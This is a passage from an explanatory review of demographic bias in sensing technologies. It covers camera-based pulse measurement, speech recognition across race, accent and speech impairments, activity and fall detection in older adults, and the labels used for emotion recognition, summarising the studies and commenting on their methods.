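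Most public collections of face videos include too few people with dark skin to show whether pulse readings are less accurate for them. *SAMA* (2026) tests a method on five of these collections and finds that none supports an analysis by skin tone. In the only one that records skin types, the error was 5.5 bpm for type III and 10.2 bpm for type IV, but each type was represented by one person. The paper also tries to compute skin colour from the videos, using the individual typology angle (ITA). The light-skinned participants in one dimly lit collection had a median ITA of −46°, which would count as dark. Skin colour has to be measured when the video is made, because dim lighting can make light skin look dark in the recording.

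### What the cleared products disclose

In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared SmartSpectra, software by the US company Presage that measures pulse and breathing rate from video. Clearance means that the FDA considers it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, in this case a camera system by Oxehealth. Only trained health workers may operate the software, on a phone in a fixed mount, and only for healthy people aged 18 to 70. A Presage technician first checks that the room is properly lit, which removes one of the main causes of unequal images.

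In the main study, at Baylor College of Medicine, the root mean square error for pulse was 1.7 bpm on an Android phone and 1.8 bpm on an iPhone. The public summary describes performance as "consistent" across sex, age, body mass index and Fitzpatrick skin tone, but gives no error for any group and doesn't state how many people had dark skin. The study had 111 evaluable participants, but the pulse results cover only 96 on Android and 92 on the iPhone, and the summary doesn't explain the difference. If the software failed to get a reading from the missing people, their skin tones would help show whether it works equally well across groups.

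Public information on other cleared products is just as limited. An Oxehealth study of 30 people found that accuracy was "maintained" across skin tones, according to Innolitics' *Vital Signs*, a summary of the FDA file. Thirty people spread evenly over the six Fitzpatrick skin types would give only five of each. Innolitics also describes a pulse app tested on 107 people of all six types, with results "consistent across subgroups" but again no figures for any subgroup.

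## Speech recognition and other uses of the microphone

Speech recognition software can get words wrong because of the recording, the speaker's voice, or the variety of the language the speaker uses. The recording depends on the microphone, the room and any noise, and the voice depends on factors such as age, pitch and illness. Language varieties differ in pronunciation and often in grammar. These causes are hard to separate because people who share an accent may also use the same type of phone, or their recordings may all come from one research project's interviews.

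### From sound to text

The software cuts the sound into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. It then combines two kinds of evidence. An acoustic model estimates how well the sound X fits a possible string of words W, and a language model estimates how likely that string is in the first place:

P(W | X) ∝ P(X | W) · P(W).

Many newer systems do both jobs in one neural network, but they still rely on both kinds of evidence.

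Noise and echoes blur the sound, so that it fits several strings of words about equally well. A hoarse or very quiet voice can have the same effect. With an accent, the sound may be clear but fit the wrong word better, as when a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin". Dialect grammar affects P(W). Suppose a speaker says "he a pastor", and the sound fits those words three times as well as "he's a pastor", but the language model gives the second version five times the probability. The software will then write "he's a pastor". *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), a study of young British men's speech, found cases where the software had inserted words that made the grammar more standard.

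Dictation systems can often handle steady noise. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares eleven of them. All eleven had a word error rate below 30% on 67 of 73 English clips recorded in quiet and on all 17 recorded with a fan running. On 13 of 16 whispered clips, at least one system had an error rate of 30% or higher.

A speaker's sex alone seems to have little consistent effect on accuracy. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two models that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. In three of four collections of recordings, error rates for men and women were similar. In the fourth, one model made significantly more errors on women's speech, while the other tended to make more on men's. The researchers warn that differences between collections may matter more than differences between groups.

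### Black and white speakers in 2020

The best-known figures on unequal speech recognition, now dated, come from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The study tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and the excerpt's length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. WER exceeded 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

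Koenecke and colleagues found that missing vocabulary did not explain the gap in accuracy, since the systems' word lists covered 98 to 99% of what both groups said. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, partly because those speakers used fewer distinct words.

The language models did handle some features of African American English poorly. For all three, "he a pastor" was much less predictable than "he's a pastor". Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied another feature, the habitual "be", as in "she be working", which means she usually works. Both systems they tested recognized this "be" less well than other uses of the word, according to the literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022).

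The strongest test in the 2020 study used 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had both said. Errors were still about twice as common for Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, had a word error rate of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Because the words were the same, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models handled differences in pronunciation and rhythm poorly.

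### Recording conditions as a rival explanation

Comparing identical phrases rules out differences in wording, but the recordings may still differ. The Black speakers came from a collection of interviews made in the eastern United States, and the white speakers from another made in California. When each group comes from a different source, a difference between the sources can look like a difference between the groups. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) call this problem confounding by provenance and examine it in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They attribute the poor results on African American English to both dialect and recording quality.

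The 2020 study's own figures allow a partial check. A linguist counted dialect features in 50 excerpts from each of the three eastern sites.

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Dialect features per word | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | Cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.09 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.05 | 20% |
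| Sacramento, California | white | Digital, 2014 | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | white | Digital, 2017 | not counted | 15% |

The cassettes may explain part of Princeville's high error rate, but not Washington's. The Washington and Rochester interviews belong to the same collection and date from the same year, yet errors were more common in Washington, where speakers used more dialect features. This suggests that dialect affects accuracy even without a difference in equipment. The comparison is not proof, because only 13 speakers came from Rochester and the rooms and microphones may have differed.

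Dialect may also explain why the error rate was higher for Black men (41%) than for Black women (30%). The men used more dialect features in the excerpts that the linguist coded.

A better design records everyone in the same way. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, who read words aloud in the frame "write … today". The four commercial systems date from 2022. (ChicanX is the study's term for Mexican American speakers, and the Yakama are a Native American people.)

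| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

White speakers had the lowest average error rate even when region and recording conditions were the same, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four speakers per group. The gap between Black and white speakers was much smaller than in 2020. Better recordings may not be the reason, because reading single words is very different from conversation.

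Scott and colleagues attribute the errors to particular vowels. For example, most people in the region pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and the software sometimes wrote "cot" when a speaker who distinguishes them said "caught". However, the three features they tabulate coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on African American speakers. Pronunciation may still be the main cause, but these features can account for only a small part of the errors.

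Herron and colleagues found the gap between otherwise similar Black and white speakers in a different set of recordings, so the evidence for a gap doesn't depend on the 2020 recordings, although the figures of 35% and 19% come from them.

### Accents and newer systems

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer speech recognition systems have closed the gap between accents, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight datasets. In each dataset, it compared a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate, usually a non-native one. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for English with a Vietnamese accent.

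The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. In one, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap grew again with the latest releases and ended at about its average for the period.

These gaps are larger than those for a typical accent because Metzger and colleagues chose the worst-served accent each time. Sixteen systems are also too few to detect a modest trend, since the rank correlation between release date and gap must be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The other six datasets therefore don't show that the gap stayed the same.

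A newer system can also be much worse for one accent. On one set of English sentences, the word error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with its predecessor in the series. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, so nobody had to adopt it for English. But developers who rarely test accents are unlikely to notice such a setback, and only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took accent diversity into account.

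Whether the gap is growing or shrinking can also depend on how one measures it. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper model on a passage that native and non-native speakers had read aloud:

| Model | WER, native | WER, non-native | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
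| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

Roll and Graham emphasize the ratio and warn that disparities worsen as models improve. But the larger model made about two-thirds fewer errors on non-native speakers, which probably matters more than the ratio to someone who has to correct the transcript. Another model they tested, Nvidia's Canary-1B, had an average WER of about 10% for people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, compared with about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress accents.

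For some dialects, part of the measured error comes from the reference transcripts. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the systems had a word error rate of 49 to 62% on Emirati Arabic with default settings, compared with less than 5% on several European languages. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a correctly recognized word can count as an error if its spelling differs from the reference. Testers would need to accept several spellings before attributing the whole gap to recognition errors.

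### Stuttering, aphasia and dementia

People who stutter may repeat a sound or a word, and the software can transcribe the repetition, drop it or replace it with something else. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. Measured against the intended words, the older version's word error rate (WER) was 23% for fluent clips and 49% for stuttered ones. The newer version reduced the WER for stuttered clips to 42% but barely changed it for fluent ones. Such short clips give a model little context, so all these rates are probably higher than they would be for longer speech.

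Whisper also sometimes invented text, such as "Thank you" or a string of animal noises. The older version did so in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, and the newer version in 2.9% and 0.9%. Repeated sounds triggered it most often, at rates of 22.6% in the older version and 6.9% in the newer one. Invented text can be more harmful than a garbled word because a reader may not recognize it as an error.

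Aphasia is difficulty producing or understanding language because of brain damage. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services in October 2023 on interviews with 321 people who have aphasia and 216 who don't. Every service had a higher word error rate for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 12% for those with anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, and 31% for those with global aphasia, the most severe form, though the study included only 12 people with global aphasia.

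Silence accounted for some of the errors. Each additional percentage point of silence in a recording raised the word error rate by about 0.2 points. Background noise had far less effect than aphasia did, but the interviews probably took place in fairly quiet rooms, so noise may matter more on a busy street.

A tester also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. If someone says "he he wanted to", a transcript could reasonably keep or drop the repeated word. All six people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked preferred a version without filler words, fragments or repetitions, although a speech therapist might need them. The choice can change which service looks best. Whisper was more accurate than Amazon's service on speech from people with aphasia when the researchers left most of the disfluencies in, and less accurate when they took them out.

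Dementia can change a person's voice. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two small versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to an Amazon voice assistant. The average word error rate was 32% for people with dementia, 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment and 12% for people with neither. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. People with dementia spoke more quietly, and their loudness varied more from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Both traits were associated with more errors.

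After adjustment for age, sex, education and other traits, the study's regression implies that the gap between people with dementia and unimpaired people was about 22 points with the smaller model and 6 points with the larger one. Both models can run on a laptop, which helps keep recordings private, but on these results a developer who chose the smaller one would put users with dementia at a much greater disadvantage.

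The study probably understates the problem in daily life. Its participants read prepared sentences, and the researchers excluded people with severe impairment, some of whom couldn't complete the commands. Two participants with dementia had trouble even saying the wake word, a problem that word error rate doesn't measure.

### Names, addresses and short requests

A low average word error rate can hide failures on the words that matter most. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded people in the United States saying street names and ran the recordings through 15 models. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the research, gives an average of 39% for 78 speakers. It also reports an 18% gap in accuracy between people whose primary language is English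 and people with another.

Street names are hard to recognize because context gives little help. After "my mother was a", a language model can narrow down the next word, but almost any name can follow "take me to". An accent that causes few errors in conversation may therefore cause many more in an address. Systems also have trouble with names and addresses when tested on speakers in general. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a system from the company Deepgram got 81% of names and 91% of other words right. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) found that models recovered plain numbers at least 98% of the time but postal addresses only 57% of the time.

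Small gaps in word accuracy also grow when a task needs several words to be right. Suppose an address has four essential parts, and the software gets each part right 95% of the time for one group and 88% for another. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole address right 81% of the time for the first group (0.95⁴) and 60% for the second (0.88⁴). In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accuracy on key names and codes correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the agents completed their tasks.

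Transcription errors can also affect judgments about the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that software for scoring how well tutors talk with their students was less accurate for Black tutors when it used automatic transcripts. Black tutors showed higher-quality discourse than white tutors in human transcripts, but not in automatic ones.

### When developers shrink the model

Pruning can widen gaps in full speech recognition as well as in keyword spotting. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of Whisper that analyzes sound. They then retrained the component that links that part to a language model, and tested each version on Fair-speech, the collection of voice commands that Herron and colleagues also used.

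| Layers removed, out of 32 | WER, everyone | WER, Asian speakers | WER, Black speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 points |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 points |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer because the average improved slightly while results for Black speakers, already the worst-served group, got worse. A developer who tested only the average would have approved the change. The p-value of 0.009 makes the 0.9-point increase look more certain than it is, because the calculation treats clips from the same speaker as independent. When more layers were removed, results got worse for everyone, and the WER for Black speakers stayed at about twice that for Asian speakers.

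On Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, removing eight layers widened the gap between speakers with US accents and those with Indian or other South Asian accents from 4.7 to 7.0 points. The average also got worse from the first step, so unlike in the earlier case, a developer would have had a warning. On Fair-speech, extra training of the language model lowered the word error rate (WER) for every group but widened the relative gap between Black and Asian speakers.

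### Breathing, heartbeats and headsets

A microphone on the chest can pick up breathing and heartbeats, but fat, muscle and breast tissue weaken the sound, especially at higher frequencies. In a larger person, a faint wheeze may therefore be too quiet to detect over the device's own noise. Breast tissue can also require placing the sensor on a different part of the chest, where heart sounds differ. A model trained mainly on lean men might mistake these changes for disease or miss a real sign of it. These mechanisms are reasons to test by sex and body size, but they don't show how large any gap is. A useful test would record the sensor's position and count unusable recordings for each group.

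Braids, thick curls or a bun may lift a headset's headband and move the microphone away from the mouth. If the distance doubles from 3 to 6 cm, the voice reaches the microphone about 6 decibels quieter, while the room noise stays the same. Hair under an ear cushion can also break the seal, which lets out the low frequencies that a microphone inside the cup needs to detect a heartbeat. Before attributing an accuracy gap to voice or accent, testers can have people wear the headset over their usual hairstyle and compare signal levels.

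## Activity recognition from motion sensors

A model can recognise one person's activities less accurately than another's even when the motion sensor measures both people equally well, because people move differently when doing the same activity. An 85-year-old who walks behind a wheeled frame keeps her hands on the handles, so her watch may record little more movement than that of a 25-year-old who is standing and chatting. Skin colour, lighting and background noise don't affect the recording. Activity recognition is the clearest example of a concept difference because similar recordings can correspond to different activities in different people.

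### From movement to a label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. It also registers gravity, so at rest it reads 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) and shows which way is down. A gyroscope measures how fast the device turns. Phones and watches use these signals to count steps, recognize activities and detect falls. Some researchers also try to infer mood from them, which the next section covers.

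Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023) used a typical sequence of steps in *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior*. Participants wore one accelerometer on the lower back and another on the thigh, each taking 50 readings per second. The software filtered the readings, cut them into five-second windows and reduced each window to 161 features. Typical features are the average reading, the spread and the strongest rhythm. A series of 1,024 small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before it, then classified the activity in each window. The labels came from a chest camera that filmed the participants' legs. A window with several activities took the label of the dominant one, so a two-second walk from the sink to the table could be missing from the labels.

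Gravity helps distinguish postures. When someone sits down, the thigh goes from vertical to horizontal, so a thigh sensor measures gravity along a different axis. The orientation of a watch doesn't distinguish sitting from standing, because an arm can hang down or rest on something in either posture.

### Slow walking at the wrist

In *Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids*, Ray, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested a published walking detector on 17 residents of retirement communities, all aged 70 or over. The detector's standard settings came from 20 datasets of 1,240 healthy people, whose average age, where recorded, was 29. For wrist data, it labels movement as walking if the movement exceeds 0.3 g, the main rhythm is between 1.4 and 2.3 steps per second, any faster rhythms are not too strong, and the pattern lasts at least six seconds.

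With these settings the detector missed nearly all of the residents' walking. Ray and colleagues then searched for settings that suited the residents better. (A rollator is a walking frame on wheels.)

| | No aid (7 people) | Cane (5) | Rollator or walker (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking detected, standard settings | 22% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Walking detected, new settings | 72% | 64% | 84% | 73% |
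| Other activities correctly excluded, standard settings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Other activities correctly excluded, new settings | 71% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

The new settings allow movements as weak as 0.1 g and rhythms as slow as 0.8 steps per second. They also allow much stronger fast rhythms, which Ray and colleagues attribute to the arm moving back and forth. Brushing teeth and washing hands produce similar rhythms, and the detector now often mistakes them for walking. Tightening the limit on fast rhythms reduced these false detections, but the detector then missed about as much walking as it had with the old settings.

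Lowering the threshold for detecting walking recovers missed walks but adds many false ones, and an invented example shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose that people walk 10% of the time, and that a faint rhythm occurs in 2% of young adults' walking, 60% of older adults' walking and 20% of everyone's other activities. When the rhythm occurs, the chance that the person is walking is about 1% for a young adult and 25% for an older one, so even in the older group, the rhythm usually comes from another activity.

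In a 15-hour waking day with one hour of walking, the standard settings would detect about 7 minutes of the walking. The new settings would detect 44 minutes, but could also count up to 3.5 hours of other activities as walking. That error would probably be smaller in practice, since the test included a lot of arm movement and most people spend much of the day sitting still.

Step counts have the same problem. The detector estimates steps per second, and with the standard settings it registered no steps during 89% of the time the residents spent walking. Its lower limit is 1.4 steps per second, or 84 a minute, so if someone shuffles along at 70 steps a minute for ten minutes, it could miss all 700 steps. Ray and colleagues did not compare step counts with a reference measurement, so their study doesn't show how far off a daily total would be. Ustad and colleagues cite evidence that commercial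 activity monitors also underestimate walking at slow speeds.

### Where the device sits

Walking with a rollator is much easier to detect from the thigh than from the wrist, because the leg swings even when the hand rests on the rollator. Ustad and colleagues took a model trained on 22 healthy young adults and tested it on 18 people aged 70 to 95. The model recognized 88% of their walking, compared with 11% for the wrist detector. The two systems also used different software, so sensor position may not explain the whole difference.

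The model trained on young adults correctly classified 87% of the recorded time for people with walking aids, compared with 92% for people without them. It labeled 100 seconds of continuous walking by one person with an aid as cycling. It also labeled more than a fifth of all lying as sitting. After the researchers added older people's recordings to the training data, accuracy rose to 93% for people with aids and 95% for those without. Only five participants used an aid, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

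The improved model worked for both age groups without using age as an input. This suggests that the original problem was partly covariate shift, because the training data lacked slow, aided walking and a shared rule could recognize it once examples were added. At the wrist, the signals of walking and other activities overlap more, so adding examples may not be enough. Where people wear the device can therefore affect whether a concept difference appears.

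*Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models* (Allahbakhshi, Röcke and Weibel, 2021) compared five sensor positions in 33 younger adults (average age 29) and 30 older adults (average age 72). Sensors at the knee usually gave the best results and those in the trouser pocket the worst, partly because devices shifted in loose pockets. The software sometimes confused older people's running with walking, presumably because they ran more slowly.

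Adding older people's data to a model trained on younger people raised its accuracy for older people by 16 percentage points in a test on real-life recordings. Age was probably not the only reason, because all the older participants recorded their real-life data in the same area, with an observer to label it, while the younger ones chose their own surroundings and labeled their own data. The added recordings therefore also gave the model information about the test area. When both groups followed the same outdoor protocol, the gain was only 4 points for the model that used all five sensor positions, and up to 8 points for models that used one.

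None of these studies included wheelchair users, who present a different problem. Pushing the wheels creates a regular arm movement without footfalls, which a watch might count as steps or ignore. A thigh sensor would correctly detect sitting but miss the exercise. A useful test would count pushes separately and also report results for powered chairs, since their users may travel a long way with hardly any arm movement.

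### Falls acted out by young volunteers

About 30% of people over 65 living in the community fall each year, according to *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020). Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* that capturing 100 real falls would still require about 300 years of recordings from one person, or one year from 300 people. Developers therefore ask volunteers to simulate falls. *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection* (2015) found that most developers used between one and eight young, healthy adults, who fell onto a pad.

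A typical fall detector computes the total acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), from the three axes. In a fall, this total drops below 1 g as the body gives way and then rises sharply on impact. Many detectors also check whether the person is lying down afterwards.

Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall detectors on 29 real falls. On average, the detectors caught 57% of them, although developers had reported rates of up to 100% for acted falls. Over a day of monitoring three patients, the detectors gave between 3 and 85 false alarms.

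One reason is that many real falls were gentler than the acted ones. One detector had an alarm threshold of 3.52 g, based on young people falling onto crash mats, while the weakest real fall peaked at 1.79 g. In 15 of the real falls, the sensor could measure up to 2 g on each axis and never reached that limit, so the total acceleration can't have exceeded 3.46 g (2 × √3). The original threshold would have missed at least those 15 of the 29 falls. Bagalà and colleagues lowered it before their test. Unlike the actors on mats, some people had hit a wall or cupboard on the way down, or landed on a bed or sofa.

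Most of the falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's and severely affects balance. Healthier older people may fall differently. *SisFall* (Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla, 2017) presents a public dataset meant to cover them, with 15 types of falls acted by 23 people aged 19 to 30 and everyday activities from both young and older people. Detectors with thresholds set on the young adults caught a smaller share of falls in the older group. But the only one of the 15 older participants who acted any falls was a 60-year-old judo expert, so the result depends on a single person who had learned how to fall. The dataset also leaves out falls on stairs, which older people had reported as common, because acting them was too dangerous.

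Acted falls can be useful if they are realistic. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) modeled its laboratory falls on the most common ways older people fall. Its detector caught 8 of 10 real falls and gave 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms per hour, or roughly one to four a day if worn around the clock. Because the test included only ten real falls, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

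### Freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease sometimes suddenly can't step forward, a symptom called freezing of gait. During an episode, some patients' legs tremble, some take tiny shuffling steps, and others don't move at all. A patient who doesn't move may produce the same signal as someone who has chosen to stand still.

Odonga, Esper and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias, Fairness, and Bias Mitigation*, tested freezing detectors on four public datasets with 10, 35, 38 and 62 patients. They compared men with women, younger with older patients, and patients who had had the disease for a shorter or longer time. The study uses two measures:

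- The *demographic parity ratio* compares how often the detector reports freezing in each group, dividing the lower rate by the higher one.
- The *equalized odds ratio* does the same for the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and keeps the smaller of the two results.

A ratio of 1 means equality. Odonga and colleagues count anything below 0.8 as biased, a threshold taken from US employment guidelines. They then tried two forms of transfer learning, in which a model first learns from other data (see "Choosing a remedy"). One used recordings of freezing from other research sites, and the other used a model trained on everyday wrist movements from 100,000 people. The table shows averages over the four datasets, calculated from the study's results for neural networks.

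| Ratio and groups | No transfer | Other freezing data | Everyday movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, sex | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity, age | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity, disease duration | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Equalized odds, sex | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Equalized odds, age | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Equalized odds, disease duration | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

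Every ratio stayed far below 0.8. Training on freezing data from other sites raised the demographic parity ratio by 0.027 on average and the equalized odds ratio by 0.039. The study's abstract reports a gain of 0.039 in demographic parity for the everyday-movement model, but its detailed results show a gain of 0.022 and a fall of 0.017 in equalized odds. That model also had a different design, so training on everyday movement may not be the only reason for the changes.

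The low ratios are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Demographic parity compares how often a model reports freezing in each group, not how accurate it is, so even a perfect detector will have a ratio below 1 if patients who have had the disease for longer freeze more often. The equalized odds ratio does compare errors, but a tiny difference can make it low. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5.

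Chance also lowers both ratios, because they always divide the smaller number by the larger one. Odonga and colleagues appear to have computed the ratios separately for each test set, which contained between 3 and 13 patients. Suppose that patients freeze 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between patients. Two groups of four patients would typically differ by about 8 points, for example 16% against 24%, even if they came from the same population. A perfect detector would then have a demographic parity ratio of about 0.67.

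The researchers suspect that the ratios for sex were low because the datasets contained too few women, but their results don't fit this explanation well. Before transfer learning, the equalized odds ratio for sex was 0.54 in the dataset with 50 men and 12 women, and 0.32 in the dataset with 19 men and 16 women. The first dataset was also the largest of the four, so its ratios would be the least affected by chance.

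### Estimating the weight of a load

Some employers use motion sensors to assess whether a job strains workers' bodies too much. Software can try to infer the weight someone is carrying from sensor recordings of how they walk. In *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation*, Rahman, Lim and Chung (2025) used recordings of 12 men and 10 women who carried boxes of 4.5, 13.6 and 22.7 kg along a corridor while wearing 12 motion sensors. They trained several kinds of model on five mixtures of the data, ranging from 90% men and 10% women to the reverse.

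Most models were more accurate for the sex that made up most of the training data. The largest reported gap was 1.49 kg, for a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its predictions on the most similar recordings in its training data. When trained mainly on men, it had larger errors for women. But its average error across all training mixtures was 6.13 kg, slightly worse than the 6.07 kg from always predicting 13.6 kg, so its gap is weak evidence of how a usable model would behave.

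Balanced training data did not always help. A support vector machine, another common type of model, had an average error 0.50 kg larger for men even when trained on equal data from both sexes. This may reflect a concept difference, since women tend to take quicker steps under a load and keep each foot on the ground for less time. The same box is also a larger share of a lighter person's weight, so a given change in gait may indicate a heavier box when the person is heavier. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models consistently underestimated men's loads.

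To reduce the gaps, Rahman and colleagues built a neural network that learns two sets of features, one for predicting sex and one for predicting the weight of the load. Training penalizes overlap between the sets, and the network uses only the second to estimate the load. It had the lowest average error, 3.42 kg, and no significant gap between the sexes with balanced data. Significant gaps remained with two of the five mixtures. Errors were larger for women when women made up 10% of the training data, and for men when men made up 30%.

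Studies like this can't easily separate sex from body size. Nair, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias in Human Activity Recognition*, found that 16 of the 17 women in their two datasets were short and 18 of the 21 men were tall, relative to the median height. They therefore tested only age and sex. They trained a model on groups of four people who were either alike or mixed in these traits, and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy rose as the training group became more mixed, but the weighted F1 score fell in the most mixed group. This score combines missed and false detections, and common activities count for more in it. When all four people differ, the model has just one example of each type, which may be too few.

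### Step goals in MyHeart Counts

Of the roughly 50,000 participants in MyHeart Counts, who used their own phones and watches, 4,920 shared step data. Yfantidou and colleagues found that the women, whom men outnumbered about five to one, also tended to own older and cheaper phones, which may record movement less accurately. They trained a model to predict the next day's steps from the previous 48 hours, as an app might do to set a personal goal, and compared groups by the disparate impact ratio:

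disparate impact ratio = P(high goal | smaller group) / P(high goal | larger group).

A ratio of 0.8 for sex would mean that women receive high goals 0.8 times as often as men. Yfantidou and colleagues treat values from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable, assuming that all groups are equally able to be active.

This ratio compares predicted goals, not accuracy. If 40% of men and 30% of women will be highly active tomorrow, a model that is always right has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while a model that gives high goals at random to 35% of each group has a ratio of 1 and passes. In the hand-load study, everyone carried the same boxes, so any difference between the average predictions for men and women had to come from errors.

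Tuning a model to a group doesn't necessarily make it treat that group better. Yfantidou and colleagues retrained the last layer of their network separately for each group, but accuracy didn't improve noticeably. The tuned models were also more biased than at least one of the general models for every trait except race, which was a narrow exception. The version for people with diabetes gave only low goals, even to those who were active, so in this case the ratio does reflect a real failure. A model trained to minimize its average error can end up this way if active people are rare in a group. If 80% of the group has low activity, always predicting "low" is right 80% of the time.

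A test of accuracy could also miss errors in the step counts, because the counts the model learns from and those it predicts come from the same devices. If someone leaves her phone on her desk every day, it will record too few steps each day. A model that predicts these low counts will look accurate, and the app will set her a goal that is too low. Finding the error would require a reference measurement, such as a step counter she wears all day.

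## Emotion and mood recognition, where the labels are uncertain

No instrument can check a person's mood the way a step counter worn all day can check a phone's step count, so developers of emotion recognition software have to treat somebody's judgment as the correct answer. That judgment may be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

### What the systems predict, and who decides what is correct

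Software that analyzes faces usually sorts each picture into one of seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Other systems, including many that analyze voices, estimate arousal (how intense an emotion is) or valence (how pleasant it is). Some wearables measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. Heat and exercise also raise it, and it doesn't show whether someone is afraid or excited. Phone apps draw on location, movement and screen use to predict how someone will answer a question about mood or a depression questionnaire.

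The labels for these systems come from four main sources, and each can be less accurate for some groups:

| Source of the label | What it records | Why it may be less accurate for one group |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | The emotion that a researcher asked for | Some groups may pose an emotion in more varied ways |
| Outside annotators | The emotion that an observer perceives | Observers may misjudge people unlike themselves |
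| Self-reports | The feeling that a person admits to | Some people may understate a feeling or skip the question |
| Clinical questionnaires | Whether symptoms add up to a set score | Tiredness and poor sleep count towards depression, but physical illness can cause them too |

There is some evidence for the second and third of these problems. In *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood*, younger adults recognized emotions more accurately on younger faces than on older ones, while older adults did equally well on both. A team of young annotators would then mislabel older faces more often. *Exploring Fairness and Socio-demographic Bias in Machine Learning* (Chaspari, 2021) describes a study of 50 couples that tried to detect conflict from speech, skin conductance, heart rate and other signals. The labels were the couples' own reports, and the share of missing reports differed between racial groups.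 The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on conflict and on non-conflict) was 55%, barely better than guessing.

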